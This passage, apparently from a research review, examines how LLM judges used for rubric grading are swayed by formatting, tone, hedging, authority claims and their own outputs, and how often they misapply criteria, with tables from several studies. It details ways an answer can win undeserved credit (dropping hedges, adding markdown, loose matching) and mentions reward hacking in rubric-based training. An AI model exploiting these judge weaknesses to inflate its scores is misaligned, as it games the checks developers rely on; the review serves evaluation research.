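Most of the judges favoured markdown far more strongly for mathematics, factual questions and coding than for creative writing. Soumik accepts that the judges may be responding to a real advantage in technical answers. The human results aren't broken down by topic, so they can't confirm this or rule it out. The human participants also saw rendered headings and bold type, whereas a language model receives the markdown symbols as text, so formatting that helps a person scan a page may not make the answer easier for a model to read.

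The scores also measure how often a judge prefers markdown, not how strongly. A judge that saw a tiny advantage in every formatted answer would score +1.00, and an advantage that small can decide a pairwise comparison.

For pairwise comparisons, Soumik recommends either giving both answers the same formatting before judging or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Some leaderboards instead correct for style statistically after the judging.

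### Formatting can make a judge choose the worse answer

Neither answer in Soumik's pairs was better than the other, so they can't show whether formatting would outweigh a real difference in quality. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs for which people had already chosen the better answer. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash remove attractive formatting from the better answer and add it to the worse one, with instructions to preserve the content. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each new pair, and the researchers kept only the 304 pairs on which it still agreed with the human choice.

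They counted how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong after the change:

- Kimi K2 Instruct: 12.2%
- o4-mini: 13.7%
- DeepSeek-R1: 17.6%
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 22.1%
- GPT-3.5 Turbo: 41.1%

The seven reward models in the study ranged from 20.4% to 50.2%.

Some of these reversals are probably noise. Zhou and colleagues used the same rewriting method to add needless specifics, such as extra figures and technical terms, to the worse answer. These additions reversed 5.6% of o4-mini's correct verdicts, 10.0% of DeepSeek-R1's and 1.7% of Claude's. Formatting had a larger effect on all three, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole result.

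The filtering step may have made the effect look smaller than it is, because it dropped any pair on which formatting misled Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik found that this model had the strongest preference for markdown of the five he tested, so the pairs most likely to mislead a judge may be missing.

Zhou and colleagues credit reasoning for the lower rates of o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude across all the biases they tested. The formatting results don't support this very well, because Kimi K2 Instruct had the lowest rate of formatting bias and isn't among the models they describe as having advanced reasoning. General capability could explain the pattern equally well.

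### Changing only the layout

In all of those tests, judges compared two answers. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to rubric grading. Its software changes an answer and has a judge grade it again with the same instruction and rubric. Three of its tests change only the layout, by altering the blank lines between paragraphs, adding spaces within lines or indenting lines.

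The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on three grading tasks. For Persuade, the judges scored school students' essays from 1 to 6. For HarmBench and FORTRESS, they mostly gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether an answer was harmful or could assist misuse. The researchers selected only ten items from each benchmark. The table shows how often the score matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

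| Task | Layout changed (range of three tests) | Paraphrased | Identical text graded again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 35.0–52.5% | 60.0% | 37.5% |
| HarmBench | 50.0–61.7% | 71.7% | 68.2% |
| FORTRESS | 72.5–82.5% | 57.5% | 83.3% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes disturb judges more than changes of wording do. That holds for Persuade and HarmBench, but the last column makes the conclusion much weaker. On Persuade, the judges matched the expected score less often when they regraded identical text than when they graded a paraphrase, so the low figures for layout are very weak evidence of a formatting effect. On HarmBench, the layout scores were 7 to 18 points below the score for identical text. That gap could be a real effect, but results for individual judges varied by much more.

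The size of the errors on Persuade gives a slightly stronger hint. In one layout test, apparently the one with blank lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were off by 1.3 points on average, compared with 0.4 when it regraded identical essays. Claude's error was 1.7 points, compared with 0.9. The other two layout tests showed no consistent increase, and each of these averages comes from about ten essays.

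Even a clear result would have shown only that layout makes scores less stable. The matching rates don't show whether scores rose or fell, and extra spaces are very different from the headings and bullet points that make an answer look thorough.

### Two ways formatting can affect a rubric score

Formatting can change a rubric score because a criterion asks for it or because the judge makes a mistake, and only the mistake is a surface bias.

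For example, someone could put the haemophilia advice under a bold "Dosing" heading without adding a dose. A judge that then marked the dosing criterion as met would be making this mistake.

Formatting may sway verdicts through a halo effect. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes a similar effect in language-model judges, "criteria entanglement", in which they give an answer similar scores on several qualities even when it is objectively weaker on some of them. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, the paper found larger reasoning models more vulnerable to this. However, its experiments examined how scores spread between criteria and did not isolate formatting as the cause.

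Developers can try to prevent such errors through the judge's instructions. The prompt in *RubricArmor* (2026) presents one criterion at a time and tells the judge not to "score the answer by its overall style" or let failures unrelated to the criterion affect the verdict. These instructions are sensible, but a judge may not follow them.

Researchers have measured formatting preferences in reasoning judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but only in overall comparisons between answers. The layout tests included Gemini 2.5 Pro and a fixed rubric, but they changed only spacing. None of these studies measured whether bold text or lists change a reasoning judge's verdict on an unrelated criterion written for the prompt. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a rubric judge that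 favoured a particular format, but they had added that preference to study its effects.

The padding experiment suggested for length would be easy to adapt to formatting. A program could strip the markdown from a set of answers without changing a word, and a reasoning judge could grade both versions, with repeated gradings of the same version as the baseline.

Other criteria explicitly assess formatting. The judge's rubric in *RPRA* (2026) has a "Malformatting" criterion, with levels that run from incorrectly formatted to perfectly formatted as requested, with no extraneous content. Under this criterion, the judge should mark an answer down if the user asked for a table and received a paragraph, but shouldn't reward added headings if the user didn't ask for any particular format.

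A correct verdict on such a criterion can still change the total considerably. Suppose the haemophilia rubric also offered 5 points for presenting the steps as a numbered list. The best of the three answers, which earned 17 points, would then score 17/30 (0.57) as prose and 22/30 (0.73) as a list, with the same medical advice. The person who writes the rubric decides whether the list deserves those points, and a more accurate judge would not change the result. These studies didn't test how accurately reasoning judges check explicit formatting requirements, many of which a program could check instead.

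Criteria such as "is clearly organised" are harder to classify. Headings are legitimate evidence of organisation, but they don't guarantee it. One could test a judge by shuffling the paragraphs of a well-organised answer while leaving the headings in place. A judge that still marks the criterion as met is probably relying on the headings rather than the order of the argument.

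## Confident tone, hedging and claimed authority

A writer can make an answer sound more confident by adding a phrase such as "I am certain that", removing a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", or citing an authority, as in "leading haematologists agree that". Judges react differently to these changes, although researchers often group them all together as confidence or assertiveness.

In linguistics, epistemic markers are phrases that show how sure a speaker is. Strengtheners express certainty, and weakeners, or hedges, express doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people also use strengtheners to persuade and hedges to be polite. A good test of a judge needs plain answers, which contain neither kind of marker, because comparing only strengthened answers with hedged ones can't show whether the judge rewards certainty or penalizes doubt.

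Tone is harder to isolate than formatting because removing a hedge can change the claim. "The capital may be Nouakchott" is a weaker claim than "the capital is Nouakchott".

### Human raters and assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under different instructions, including one to be cautious and uncertain and another to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then answered yes-or-no questions about whether each answer contained specific kinds of error. For factual errors, they were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a smaller set of answers themselves. The table shows how often the crowdworkers and the researchers reported a factual error.

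| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, although the researchers found the most errors there. The researchers' figures are rough because they checked only 300 answers, about 60 for each of five instructions. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims that could be wrong, so tone was not the only difference. Even so, the gap between crowdworkers and researchers was about four times as large for authoritative answers as for cautious ones.

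This result matters for rubrics because "Is the response factually incorrect?" is an absence-based criterion. The crowdworkers seem to have trusted assertive answers too much, even though they had a narrow question and instructions for checking it. A separate group of raters, who rated overall quality, also tended to prefer assertive answers. The correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues note that answers may seem more assertive to people because they are good.

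### Human raters and hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted hedges (phrases expressing uncertainty) and strengtheners (phrases expressing certainty) in four preference datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Strengtheners were also less common in the preferred texts, at 2.72% compared with 2.95%, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the raters had liked expressions of certainty.

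The reward model showed the same order of preference much more strongly. It scored questions about capital cities followed by only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengthened openings 0.82 and hedged openings −1.86. The openings didn't name a city, so accuracy can't explain the differences in score.

Accuracy may explain part of the penalty for hedging in the preference data. When Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, 53% of the answers with strengtheners were correct, compared with 32% of those with hedges. A rater who marked down hedged answers from such models would often have marked down wrong answers.

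Another of their experiments suggests why adding "I'm certain" brings no advantage. Participants saw only the opening of an answer to a difficult trivia question and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on hedged openings about 10% of the time, but on both plain and strengthened openings nearly 90% of the time, so they already took a plain statement as confident.

### Hedged answers and language-model judges

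*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called EMBER to measure how these phrases affect language-model judges. The paper tests five judges, all of which are now well out of date and none of which is a reasoning model.

In the first part of EMBER, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and one answer to grade, and decides whether that answer is correct. This is close to grading a factual criterion in a rubric. Each of the 2,000 answers has a plain, a strengthened and a hedged version. GPT-4o inserted the strengthening and hedging phrases, drawing on those that Zhou and colleagues had found most often in model output, and people checked the results.

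The second part has 823 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to an instruction, and the judge has to choose the correct one. Either answer can be plain, strengthened or hedged, which gives nine combinations. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders.

The table shows how many percentage points a judge's accuracy changed when the correct answer contained a strengthener or a hedge instead of being plain. The single answers here are 844 correct answers by GPT-4. In the pairs, the incorrect answer stayed plain.

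| Judge | Single answer, strengthened | Single answer, hedged | Pair, strengthened | Pair, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −4.9 | −47.2 | −9.6 | −30.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.4 | −3.0 | −5.2 | −16.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −4.7 | −5.2 | −6.9 | −19.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0 | +2.0 | −3.1 | −6.6 |
| GPT-4o | −1.5 | −19.0 | −2.4 | −5.0 |

Most of the judges were biased against hedging, but in the pairs every judge favoured plain answers over strengthened ones. With these judges, a model could raise its score by dropping its hedges, but not by adding "I am certain".

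Some judges rejected more wrong answers when those answers were hedged. Llama 3 8B rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's incorrect answers in their plain form and 87.2% when they were hedged. But it also rejected about half of the correct answers when they were hedged, so it had not become better at spotting errors.

Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges are more robust. Their results for pairs of answers support this, but those for single answers are less consistent. GPT-4o lost 19.0 points on hedged answers by GPT-4, far more than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 6.6 points on hedged answers by another system, Newbing. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of GPT-4's correct answers when they contained a hedge.

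One objection is that some of the inserted phrases do more than express doubt. About a fifth of the hedges were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" or "seems unlikely". A judge could reasonably doubt that an answer opening with "I don't know" asserts what follows.

The human results make this objection less convincing. Nine people, three for each version, graded 100 of the single answers with the reference answer in front of them. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers, 87.3% on strengthened ones and 87.0% on hedged ones. The sample is small, but the comparison suggests that people can ignore a hedge when they know the correct answer. Several language models marked hedged answers down even though they had the same reference.

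The penalty for hedging was large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons when neither used epistemic markers. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

They also tried warning the judges that epistemic markers "may be deceiving" and, separately, asking them to reason step by step before giving a verdict. Both methods reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The step-by-step result is encouraging, but a reasoning model may behave differently from an ordinary model prompted to reason.

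### Reasoning judges and claimed authority

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested how appeals to authority affect the judgments of DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b, a smaller reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from Llama 3.3 70B. They compared both with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, the closest models without a reasoning stage, and with GPT-4o.

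The researchers added a statement that an authority backed a wrong answer. In one example, the question is which element has the symbol Na, and the added statement is that a renowned Harvard chemist chose nitrogen. They used four preference datasets, in which the judge picks the better of two answers, and four sets of factual questions with ten options each. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the statement was added, and the first column of results is the average for the four preference datasets.

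| Judge | Preference data | Mathematics | Chemistry | History | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 72.5 → 75.0 | 94 → 91 | 91 → 78 | 69 → 52 | 82 → 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.3 → 68.0 | 60 → 33 | 51 → 20 | 67 → 49 | 78 → 66 |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | 62.5 → 65.5 | 57 → 38 | 40 → 38 | 61 → 29 | 71 → 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.8 → 71.0 | 41 → 29 | 40 → 20 | 69 → 52 | 76 → 70 |
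| GPT-4o | 72.3 → 77.5 | 53 → 43 | 53 → 38 | 74 → 75 | 80 → 78 |

The authority statements did little to reduce judges' accuracy on preference data, and some judges became more accurate. On factual questions, accuracy mostly fell, often by more than ten points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models defer to expertise when a question is technical and they lack confidence, but rely more on their own reasoning in preference tasks. In one chemistry question, DeepSeek-R1 began its written reasoning with the right answer, then switched to the cited one. The researchers propose that the gains on preference data may occur because a citation prompts the model to check the answer more carefully.

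That second explanation is speculative, and noise could account for some of the gains. The largest gain was GPT-4o's rise from 66% to 80% on the Emerton dataset. In the paper's three other experiments, GPT-4o scored between 76% and 80% on the unaltered Emerton questions, so its starting score in the authority experiment was unusually low. R1-70b's accuracy on unaltered mathematics questions also varied across the experiments, from 37% to 57%, a range as wide as its apparent drop. DeepSeek-R1's losses in history and psychology are more convincing, because both scores fell below every result it had achieved on the unaltered questions.

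Reasoning did not consistently protect the models. Averaged over the four factual subjects, DeepSeek-R1 lost about 11 points and DeepSeek-V3 lost 22, but R1-70b lost about 20 and Llama 3.3 lost 14. DeepSeek-R1 did best in mathematics, where it could work out the answer. In history, it lost 17 points, the same as Llama. The padding tests showed a similar pattern.

Other kinds of endorsement can reduce accuracy on preference data much more. When the researchers claimed that most people favoured the wrong answer, DeepSeek-R1's average accuracy on the same four datasets fell from about 70% to 50%.

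Prompting helped judges resist claims of authority. In chemistry, telling judges not to trust a claim just because an expert had made it raised their average accuracy from 39% to 53%, and a general instruction to reflect on possible bias raised it to 55%.

These results may not carry over directly to rubric grading. In the example about sodium, the statement about the chemist comes after the options and is not part of any answer. A rubric judge would normally see such a claim only inside the answer it was grading, where it might be easier to recognise as an assertion by the model that wrote the answer. A criterion that states the correct fact would also reduce the judge's uncertainty.

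### Assertive wording and the judge's explanation

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested assertive wording without a false claim of authority. They gave judges two summaries of the same document, one of which they had rewritten to sound more assertive while keeping its facts. In most of their experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so a judge had little reason to prefer either.

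The judges were five open models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr families. None was a reasoning model. The researchers prompted them to explain their verdicts in three ways:

- **Direct verdict:** The judge chooses a summary or declares a tie, with a brief explanation.
- **Structured chain of thought:** The judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding.
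- **Proof before preference:** The judge first writes notes on those four criteria and supports them with quotations. It then scores the summaries using only the notes, which it can't change.

The study compares the verdicts with those the same judge gave, under the same prompt, before the rewriting. Let $a$ be the increase in the share of verdicts for the assertive summary, $o$ the increase for the other summary and $t$ the increase in ties, with any decrease counted as zero. The two main measures are then

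$$\text{shift} = a, \qquad \text{anchoring} = \frac{a}{a+o+t}$$

The shift measures how many more comparisons the assertive summary won. Anchoring is the share of the overall movement in the verdicts that favored that summary. The third measure is the share of explanations whose wording matched the assertive tone, for example by praising the summary's precision. The table gives the range across the five judges.

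| Prompt | Shift | Anchoring | Explanations matching the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0.04–0.11 | 0.35–0.65 | 48–67% |
| Structured chain of thought | 0.08–0.14 | 0.90–0.96 | 50–70% |
| Proof before preference | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.15 | 18–26% |

Assertive wording had the most effect under structured chain of thought. Tapwal and colleagues attribute this to criteria such as fluency, which a judge can use to justify rewarding an assertive tone. The judge doesn't have to find evidence first, so it can form a preference and then explain it using the criteria. Proof before preference makes this harder because the judge must quote evidence before choosing, and more assertive wording adds no new facts to quote.

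The anchoring scores exaggerate the difference between the first two prompts, whose shifts overlap. An increase of 0.10 for the assertive summary and 0.01 for ties would give an anchoring score of 0.91, even though the assertive summary would have gained only ten wins per hundred comparisons. Before the rewriting, the judges almost never declared a tie under the direct prompt, but declared one in 71% to 84% of cases under structured chain of thought. This high initial rate left less room for ties to increase, which tends to push the anchoring score up.

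It is also unclear how much the judges reasoned before deciding. The paper says structured chain of thought requires notes and scores before the verdict, but the printed prompt specifies only a verdict followed by an explanation. If the judges followed that format, their explanation came too late to influence the verdict. The paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs.

The most useful idea here for rubric grading is to make the judge quote the passage that meets a criterion before it gives a verdict. This could reduce the influence of tone, since proof before preference worked for small judges comparing summaries, but nobody has shown that it also works for reasoning judges grading single answers.

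### When tone should affect a rubric score

Suppose the haemophilia rubric had only two criteria. One gives 7 points for mentioning fluid resuscitation. The other, invented for this example, gives 5 points for saying that the cause of the falling blood pressure is uncertain. The table shows the correct verdicts on five versions of an answer and each version's score under the usual weighted sum.

| Answer | Mentions fluids (+7) | Says the cause is uncertain (+5) | Score |
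|---|---|---|---|
| Give intravenous fluids. The joint bleed is causing the low blood pressure. | met | not met | 0.58 |
| Definitely give intravenous fluids. The joint bleed is certainly causing the low blood pressure. | met | not met | 0.58 |
| Leading haematologists recommend intravenous fluids. The joint bleed is causing the low blood pressure. | met | not met | 0.58 |
| I'm not completely sure, but give intravenous fluids. The joint bleed is causing the low blood pressure. | met | not met | 0.58 |
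| Give intravenous fluids. The joint bleed may be causing the low blood pressure, but the cause is not yet certain. | met | met | 1.00 |

The first four answers should get the same score. The extra certainty, the appeal to haematologists and the hedge in the fourth answer don't change whether an answer mentions fluids. The hedge also earns no credit under the second criterion because it expresses doubt about the treatment rather than the cause.

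The last answer deserves its higher score because the rubric asks for that particular doubt. A judge biased against hedging might recognise the doubt but still mark the fluids criterion as not met because the answer sounds unsure. The score would then fall to 5/12, or 0.42, and the best answer would rank below the other four.

The wording of a criterion determines how much doubt an answer can express and still meet it. For example, "Fluids are sometimes used here, but I would not advise them" would meet a criterion that requires the answer to mention fluids, but not one that requires it to recommend them.

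Tone appears to be the least tested of the three surface biases in reasoning judges. For length and formatting, researchers have measured how reasoning models choose between whole answers. The main tests of hedging and assertive wording used non-reasoning models, and the test of reasoning models covered claims of authority. None of these studies had a reasoning judge grade plain, more assertive and hedged versions of the same answer against criteria written for the prompt.

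EMBER's method would suit such a test. As with length, the researchers would need to report individual verdicts, because points gained for expressing doubt could offset points wrongly lost on the facts.

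## How closely judges follow the written criterion

A written criterion limits bias from length, formatting and tone only if it determines the judge's verdict. The rate at which judges misapply criteria therefore indicates how much these features could affect verdicts, even in studies that did not vary them.

### Agreement with stronger judges

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this rate when choosing judges for their training runs. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and each candidate judge graded the answers against the rubrics. The researchers compared these verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

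The table shows how often each candidate agreed with the panel. "False credit" is the percentage of all verdicts in which the candidate marked a criterion as met and the panel did not. In the remaining disagreements, the candidate withheld credit that the panel gave.

| Judge | Medical: agreement | Medical: false credit | Science: agreement | Science: false credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
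| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 90.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 84.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The best candidates were nearly as consistent as the panel, whose members each agreed with the other two in 95% to 97% of cases. The weaker judges mostly erred by being too generous. In medicine, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly gave credit in 37.1% of verdicts and wrongly withheld it in 1.0%.

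Even a low error rate adds up over a long rubric. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed in detail had about 26 criteria each. At the rates in the table, GPT-OSS-120B would give false credit for about one criterion per answer, GPT-4o-mini for nearly three and Qwen3-30B-A3B for nearly ten.

The table doesn't show how much reasoning helps, because the judges also differ in size and training. The GPT-5 and GPT-OSS models, unlike GPT-4o-mini, reason before they reply. But even among the three GPT-5 models, agreement in science falls from 93.0% for the largest to 84.8% for the smallest. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which can run with or without a reasoning stage, did worst of all.

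GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the panel on 8% of medical verdicts. If the panel was always right, those were its only errors, so surface features could explain at most 8% of its verdicts. That is much less than the strong preferences for markdown in pairwise tests might suggest. However, the panel may share some of the candidates' biases, and a shared mistake would count as agreement.

A comparison with human experts suggests that strong models may agree with each other partly because they make the same errors. Medical and science experts marked about 3,200 verdicts in each field, on answers by older GPT-4 models. Mahmoud and colleagues scored each judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies the criteria that experts passed and those they failed. GPT-OSS-120B and the panel members scored about 80 out of 100 in both fields, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.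 GPT-OSS-120B therefore led GPT-4o-mini by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 9 points in medicine and 16 in science when judges were scored on agreement with the panel. These gaps aren't directly comparable because the measures and answers differ.

### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues also examined 53,447 cases from their training runs in which the training judge gave credit but all three panel members refused it. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining each error, and a smaller model sorted the errors into types.

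One criterion in their medical rubrics requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The table illustrates the three main types with invented answers that should all fail this criterion.

| Error | Share of cases | Answer that should fail | Why a judge might pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit on a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy." | One required part is there, and the judge overlooks the missing dilution. |
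| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy and often reflects normal changes in the blood." | The judge knows the mechanism and assumes the answer means it. |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | "Blood volume and heart output both rise in pregnancy." | The answer is on the right topic, so the judge doesn't check the exact claim. |

Most of the partial-credit errors involved a missing part, as in the example, even though the grading instruction requires every part to hold. Few involved a list that was too short.

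GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions with both judges. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the three types reflect general limits of rubric grading rather than the weaknesses of one model. With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, false credit also became more common as training went on.

None of the types mentions length, formatting or tone, but the method was unlikely to detect their influence. GPT-5.4 was given the criterion and the judges' explanations, but not the answer. It was also instructed to name the requirement the judge had failed to enforce, so describing a persuasive layout was not part of its task.

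Surface features could plausibly contribute to all three types, although this is an inference that the study did not test:

- **Partial credit:** A longer answer is more likely to contain at least one of the required parts. If the parts would normally appear several paragraphs apart, the judge may also be less likely to notice that one is missing.
- **Unstated content:** A fluent, confident answer sounds as if its author understands the subject, which may encourage the judge to fill in a missing step.
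- **Imprecise matching:** A long answer covers more topics, and its headings name them prominently, so there are more places where a judge could find a loose match.

Length could raise the rate of false credit even if the judge had no preference for long answers. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts each near miss 5% of the time, independently of the others. An answer with one near miss gets false credit 5% of the time. For a longer answer with four, the probability is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. Such a judge might ignore pure repetition, so a test that only repeats existing text could fail to detect the problem.

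### Reversing the criterion

A judge that follows the written criterion should usually change its verdict when the criterion's meaning is reversed. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, keeping each answer the same and having Mistral-7B rewrite a criterion to mean the opposite. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model without a reasoning stage.

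The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's. Bagaria and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge responds poorly to changes in the criterion.

The breakdown makes the result less alarming, because most of the verdicts that didn't flip were "not met" both times, which can be correct. These made up 82.4% of all cases for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama. For example, an answer that never mentions fluids fails both the original criterion "recommends fluids" and the reversed criterion "recommends against fluids". The verdict would have to change only if the reversed criterion were a strict negation, such as "does not recommend fluids".

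Marking both versions as met is much harder to defend, but Gemma did so in only 0.8% of cases and Llama in 3.1%. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand but give no error rate for Mistral-7B's rewrites, so it is unclear how many of the unchanged verdicts were judge errors.

A companion test is more concerning. Mistral-7B wrote two answers to the same prompt, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it, and the same judge graded both. Across 493 pairs, the judge correctly passed the first answer and failed the second in 37.7% of cases. It did the reverse in 17.8% and gave both answers the same verdict in 44.4%. Random verdicts would give about 25% in each direction, so the judge did better than chance, but not by much. Some errors may again come from Mistral-7B, which could have failed to write an answer that met the criterion.

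Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If few answers give an exact dose, for example, a classifier can learn that criteria about exact doses usually fail.

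These tests show that a rubric can't make up for a weak judge, but they provide little evidence about reasoning judges. Repeating them with a reasoning judge and strict negations would be more informative.

### Self-preference under objective criteria

A criterion with a definite answer should leave the least room for bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check. Some came from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". Others came from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where each criterion was whether the code would pass a particular test. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged their own and each other's.

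Pombal and colleagues first found the criteria that an answer had failed, then calculated how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. Their main measure is

$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{false-pass rate on the judge's own answers}}{\text{average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Unrelated models are those outside the judge's family. The table shows the false-pass rates and overall accuracy for five of the judges.

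| Judge | IFEval: accuracy | IFEval: own answers | IFEval: others' answers | LiveCodeBench: accuracy | LiveCodeBench: own answers | LiveCodeBench: others' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 22% | 15% | 97% | 38% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 24% | 19% | 91% | 20% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 36% | 37% | 95% | 30% | 17% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 89% | 80% | 62% | 65% | 6% | 8% |
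| Gemma 3 27B | 89% | 95% | 88% | 77% | 52% | 51% |

The clearest case is GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench. It judged 97% of the tests correctly, but it marked as passed 38% of those its own code had failed, giving a ratio of about 20. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5's IFEval figure is based on only 32 failed criteria.

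The table also shows why overall accuracy can be misleading. The models met about 90% of the IFEval criteria, so a judge that always answered "met" would have been about 90% accurate. Gemma 3 27B was 89% accurate while marking nearly every failed criterion as met. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see little difference between Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5.

It is less certain that these judges actually prefer their own work. If GPT-5 misunderstands a programming problem, it may write faulty code and then make the same mistake when judging it. To try to rule out difficulty as an explanation, Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. However, an average across judges doesn't show which problems GPT-5 in particular misunderstands, so repeated mistakes remain a plausible explanation.

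There is some evidence that the writing itself matters. On LiveCodeBench, nine open-weight judges had a combined ratio of 1.88 for answers they recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. On IFEval, the two ratios were much closer, at 1.16 and 1.09.

Self-preference also increased with length on two benchmarks. The ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's answers to 5.32 for the longest on LiveCodeBench, and from 0.96 to 1.10 on HealthBench. There was no clear trend on IFEval. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer answers are harder to evaluate. These answers were not padded, so harder tasks may have caused both the extra length and the errors.

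### The effect of the grading format

Pombal and colleagues used the open-weight judges and IFEval to compare rubric grading with pairwise comparison and with direct assessment, in which the judge reads one answer and estimates what fraction of the criteria it meets.

Self-preference was significantly worse in pairwise comparison than in the other two formats. Rubric grading had no clear advantage over direct assessment.

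The judges saw the same criteria in every format, so the criteria can't explain why pairwise comparison did worse. A more likely reason is that pairwise comparison places the judge's own answer next to a competitor's. This is some evidence that the large pairwise preferences for length and formatting would shrink when a judge grades one answer at a time, although the experiment measured only self-preference.

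Asking a judge about one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than asking about all the criteria together. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a judge to explain away a failure in its own answer.

More reasoning did not reduce self-preference. GPT-5's ratio on IFEval ranged from 1.47 to 1.71 across effort settings, with no consistent trend. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, moving from the default setting to low reasoning effort raised accuracy from 84% to 92% and the ratio from 0.98 to 1.56. The ratio can rise even when the judge makes fewer errors on its own answers, as long as its errors on other models' answers fall faster. The confidence intervals are also wide.

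A majority vote of five judges from different families helped more, cutting the ratio for GPT-5's LiveCodeBench answers from about 20 to about 4. Some of the remaining effect may come from mistakes the judges share.

### When a rubric makes a judge less accurate

*Curse of Knowledge* tested whether rubrics help judges identify the better of two answers. The judge gave each answer a numerical score instead of separate met-or-not-met verdicts. The experiment included three reasoning models: QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini.

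The researchers ran the test on ordinary pairs and on pairs in which the weaker answer superficially fitted the rubric. The table shows the judges' accuracy with and without the rubric.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs: no rubric | Ordinary pairs: rubric | Superficially fitted: no rubric | Superficially fitted: rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
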